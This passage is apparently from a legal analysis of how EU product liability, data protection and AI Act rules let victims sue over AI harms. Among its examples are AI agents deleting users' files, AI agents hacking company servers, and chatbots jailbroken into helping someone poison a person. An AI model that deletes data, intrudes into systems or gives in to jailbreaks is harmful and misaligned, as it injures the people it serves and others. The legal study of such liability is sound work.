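| An AI agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
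| A fraudster persuades a woman to send him money | No |
| Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a woman | Not for the invasion of privacy alone |
| A hiring tool discriminates against an applicant | No |
| AI agents hack a company's servers | No |

The directive's list of harms leaves out much of what Americans are suing AI companies for. Hugging Face could not sue under the directive over the attack by OpenAI's agents, and most of the women in the Grok suits would need medical evidence. But the list covers the most serious injuries, and a company cannot limit its liability for them in its terms of service.

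### When a criminal used the model

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability to the victim if a defect in its product also caused the damage. In the earlier example under California's Proposition 51, OpenAI would owe $2.5 million of the family's $10.5 million. Under the European rule, a developer whose defective product contributed to the same injury would owe all the compensation that national law provides. It would have to seek the criminal's share from him, so the developer, not the victim, would bear the risk that he cannot pay.

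The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use," which includes some misuse, such as misuse by children. One passage in the directive's preamble describes foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour." If a user sabotages a boiler with a chatbot's help, that behaviour is unlawful, so the developer has a decent argument that the chatbot did not have to be safe against such a user.

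The injured woman can answer that the passage explains the presumption about obvious malfunctions, and that courts must consider all the circumstances when they decide whether a product is defective. The directive's example of a third party is someone who exploits a security flaw, which is often a crime. That example fits her case best if her former husband used a known jailbreak, which also exploits a weakness in the product's protections, and less well if he simply asked and the chatbot answered. Even so, a court could reasonably find that the public expects a chatbot not to help someone poison his former wife.

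The developer could also argue that the answer was only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. As with the American case on the mushroom encyclopedia, the injured woman would do better to base her claim against the developer on the chatbot's missing safeguards than on the accuracy of its answer.

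A developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence might cover a completely new kind of attack but is very unlikely to cover a well-known jailbreak. A company that runs its own model remains liable for defects that arise after release, including those caused by its failure to supply necessary safety updates.

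The grandmother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice would recover nothing under the directive, however defective the voice model was, because her loss is purely financial. If the fraud made her clinically depressed, she could claim for her treatment but not for the $9,000, which the depression did not cause. She would have to sue under national law to recover that money. French law generally makes people pay for financial losses that their fault causes, while German law allows such claims much less readily unless the company broke a law meant to protect her. In France, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have made her claim easier to prove.

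### Open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes an image model for anyone to use and change, the university is not liable under the directive for what people do with it. If a company builds that model into a paid app, the company is liable for the model's defects. But if a criminal downloads the model directly, the victim has nobody else to sue under the directive.

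A company that publishes a model free of charge may not qualify for the exemption, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that the exemption covers a free tool on a company's own website. A developer that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services would probably face the same objection. A model whose license forbids certain uses could also fail to meet the directive's description of open-source software, which anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute.

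Removing a model's safeguards would probably count as a substantial modification. Anyone who removes them and supplies the altered model commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. The original developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later and outside its control. The victim could argue, as in the American cases on removable safety guards, that the design was defective from the start. That argument is plausible against a commercial developer, but it fails under the exemption if the original release was noncommercial.

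### Collective suits and data protection claims

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organizations, such as consumer associations, sue for an injunction or compensation on behalf of consumers. They can sue over violations of listed EU laws, including those on product liability and data protection. Unlike the lead plaintiff in an American class action, the organization needs the state's approval and normally has to pay the company's legal costs if it loses.

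Member states can choose whether consumers must opt in to a suit or are included unless they opt out. Suppose a faulty AI agent deletes personal files belonging to 200,000 people, who each spend €60 to restore them. The company faces a claim for €12 million if everyone is included, but only €600,000 if people have to opt in and 5 percent do. With no fixed sums to raise that figure, a consumer association may decide the case is not worth the risk.

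Data protection law is an example of a law that allows private claims without setting fixed sums. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets anyone who suffers financial or other damage from a violation claim compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sued Austria's postal service for using an algorithm to link him to a political party. The Court of Justice held that a violation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to be serious.

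The awards are often small. In 2021, data on about 533 million Facebook users appeared online after strangers exploited a search feature, and thousands of Germans sued. Germany's highest civil court held in November 2024 that losing control of one's data is itself damage, much as the Illinois court had held for a boy's thumbprint. But the German court suggested that about €100 might be enough, compared with at least $1,000 under the Illinois law. A German consumer federation then brought a collective suit against Meta over the same leak. Even small sums can matter if a suit covers everyone. At €100 each, 6 million users would be owed €600 million.

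Article 82 is also useful against companies that blame criminals for the harm. After hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the agency could not avoid liability merely because a third party had stolen the data. To avoid it, the agency had to prove that it was in no way responsible. The young man whose voice the scammer cloned could use Article 82 if the app processed his recordings unlawfully, though he might receive only a small sum for distress. His grandmother could also try to claim, because the article gives the right to compensation to "any person" who suffers damage, including financial damage, but a court might limit that right to people whose own data the company handled.

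### Suing over a breach of the AI Act

The AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation, but a breach of the Act can support a private claim under another law. Injured people can also complain to a regulator. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

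The most direct route is the product liability directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. This presumption will be most useful against "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, but the AI Act's duties for them will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while a code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive precautions. The code is voluntary, so ignoring it does not by itself trigger the presumption, but a victim could argue that the code shows what the act's binding duty to reduce "systemic" risks requires.

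National tort law offers another route. In *QB v. Mercedes-Benz* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving cars also protect individual buyers. Member states therefore had to let buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software claim compensation from the manufacturer, although the rules did not mention such claims. This is nearly the opposite of the American approach in *Sandoval*. The AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, so victims have a good argument that courts should treat it the same way. Developers can answer that lawmakers considered a separate law on AI liability and did not adopt it.

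Consumer associations can also sue over breaches of the AI Act, because the Act is one of the laws the Representative Actions Directive covers. They could seek an order to stop a violation, but any claim for compensation would still depend on rights in other laws.

### How far the member states have got

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the product liability directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other states had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on October 8, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4.

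The national laws will also differ. Finland will not let companies argue that nobody could have discovered a defect, and Finland and Sweden have proposed easier tests for the presumptions in complex cases. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to sue in the country whose law favors them most.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. A model released in November remains under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Developers often replace their hosted models, so the new rules should soon cover most of them. An open model that people downloaded before December 9 could remain under the old rules for years.

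If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a company under the directive alone, because a directive binds states, not private companies. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can. If the law cannot be read that way, the victim may be able to sue the state for failing to pass the required law, under the Court of Justice's decision in *Francovich* (1991).
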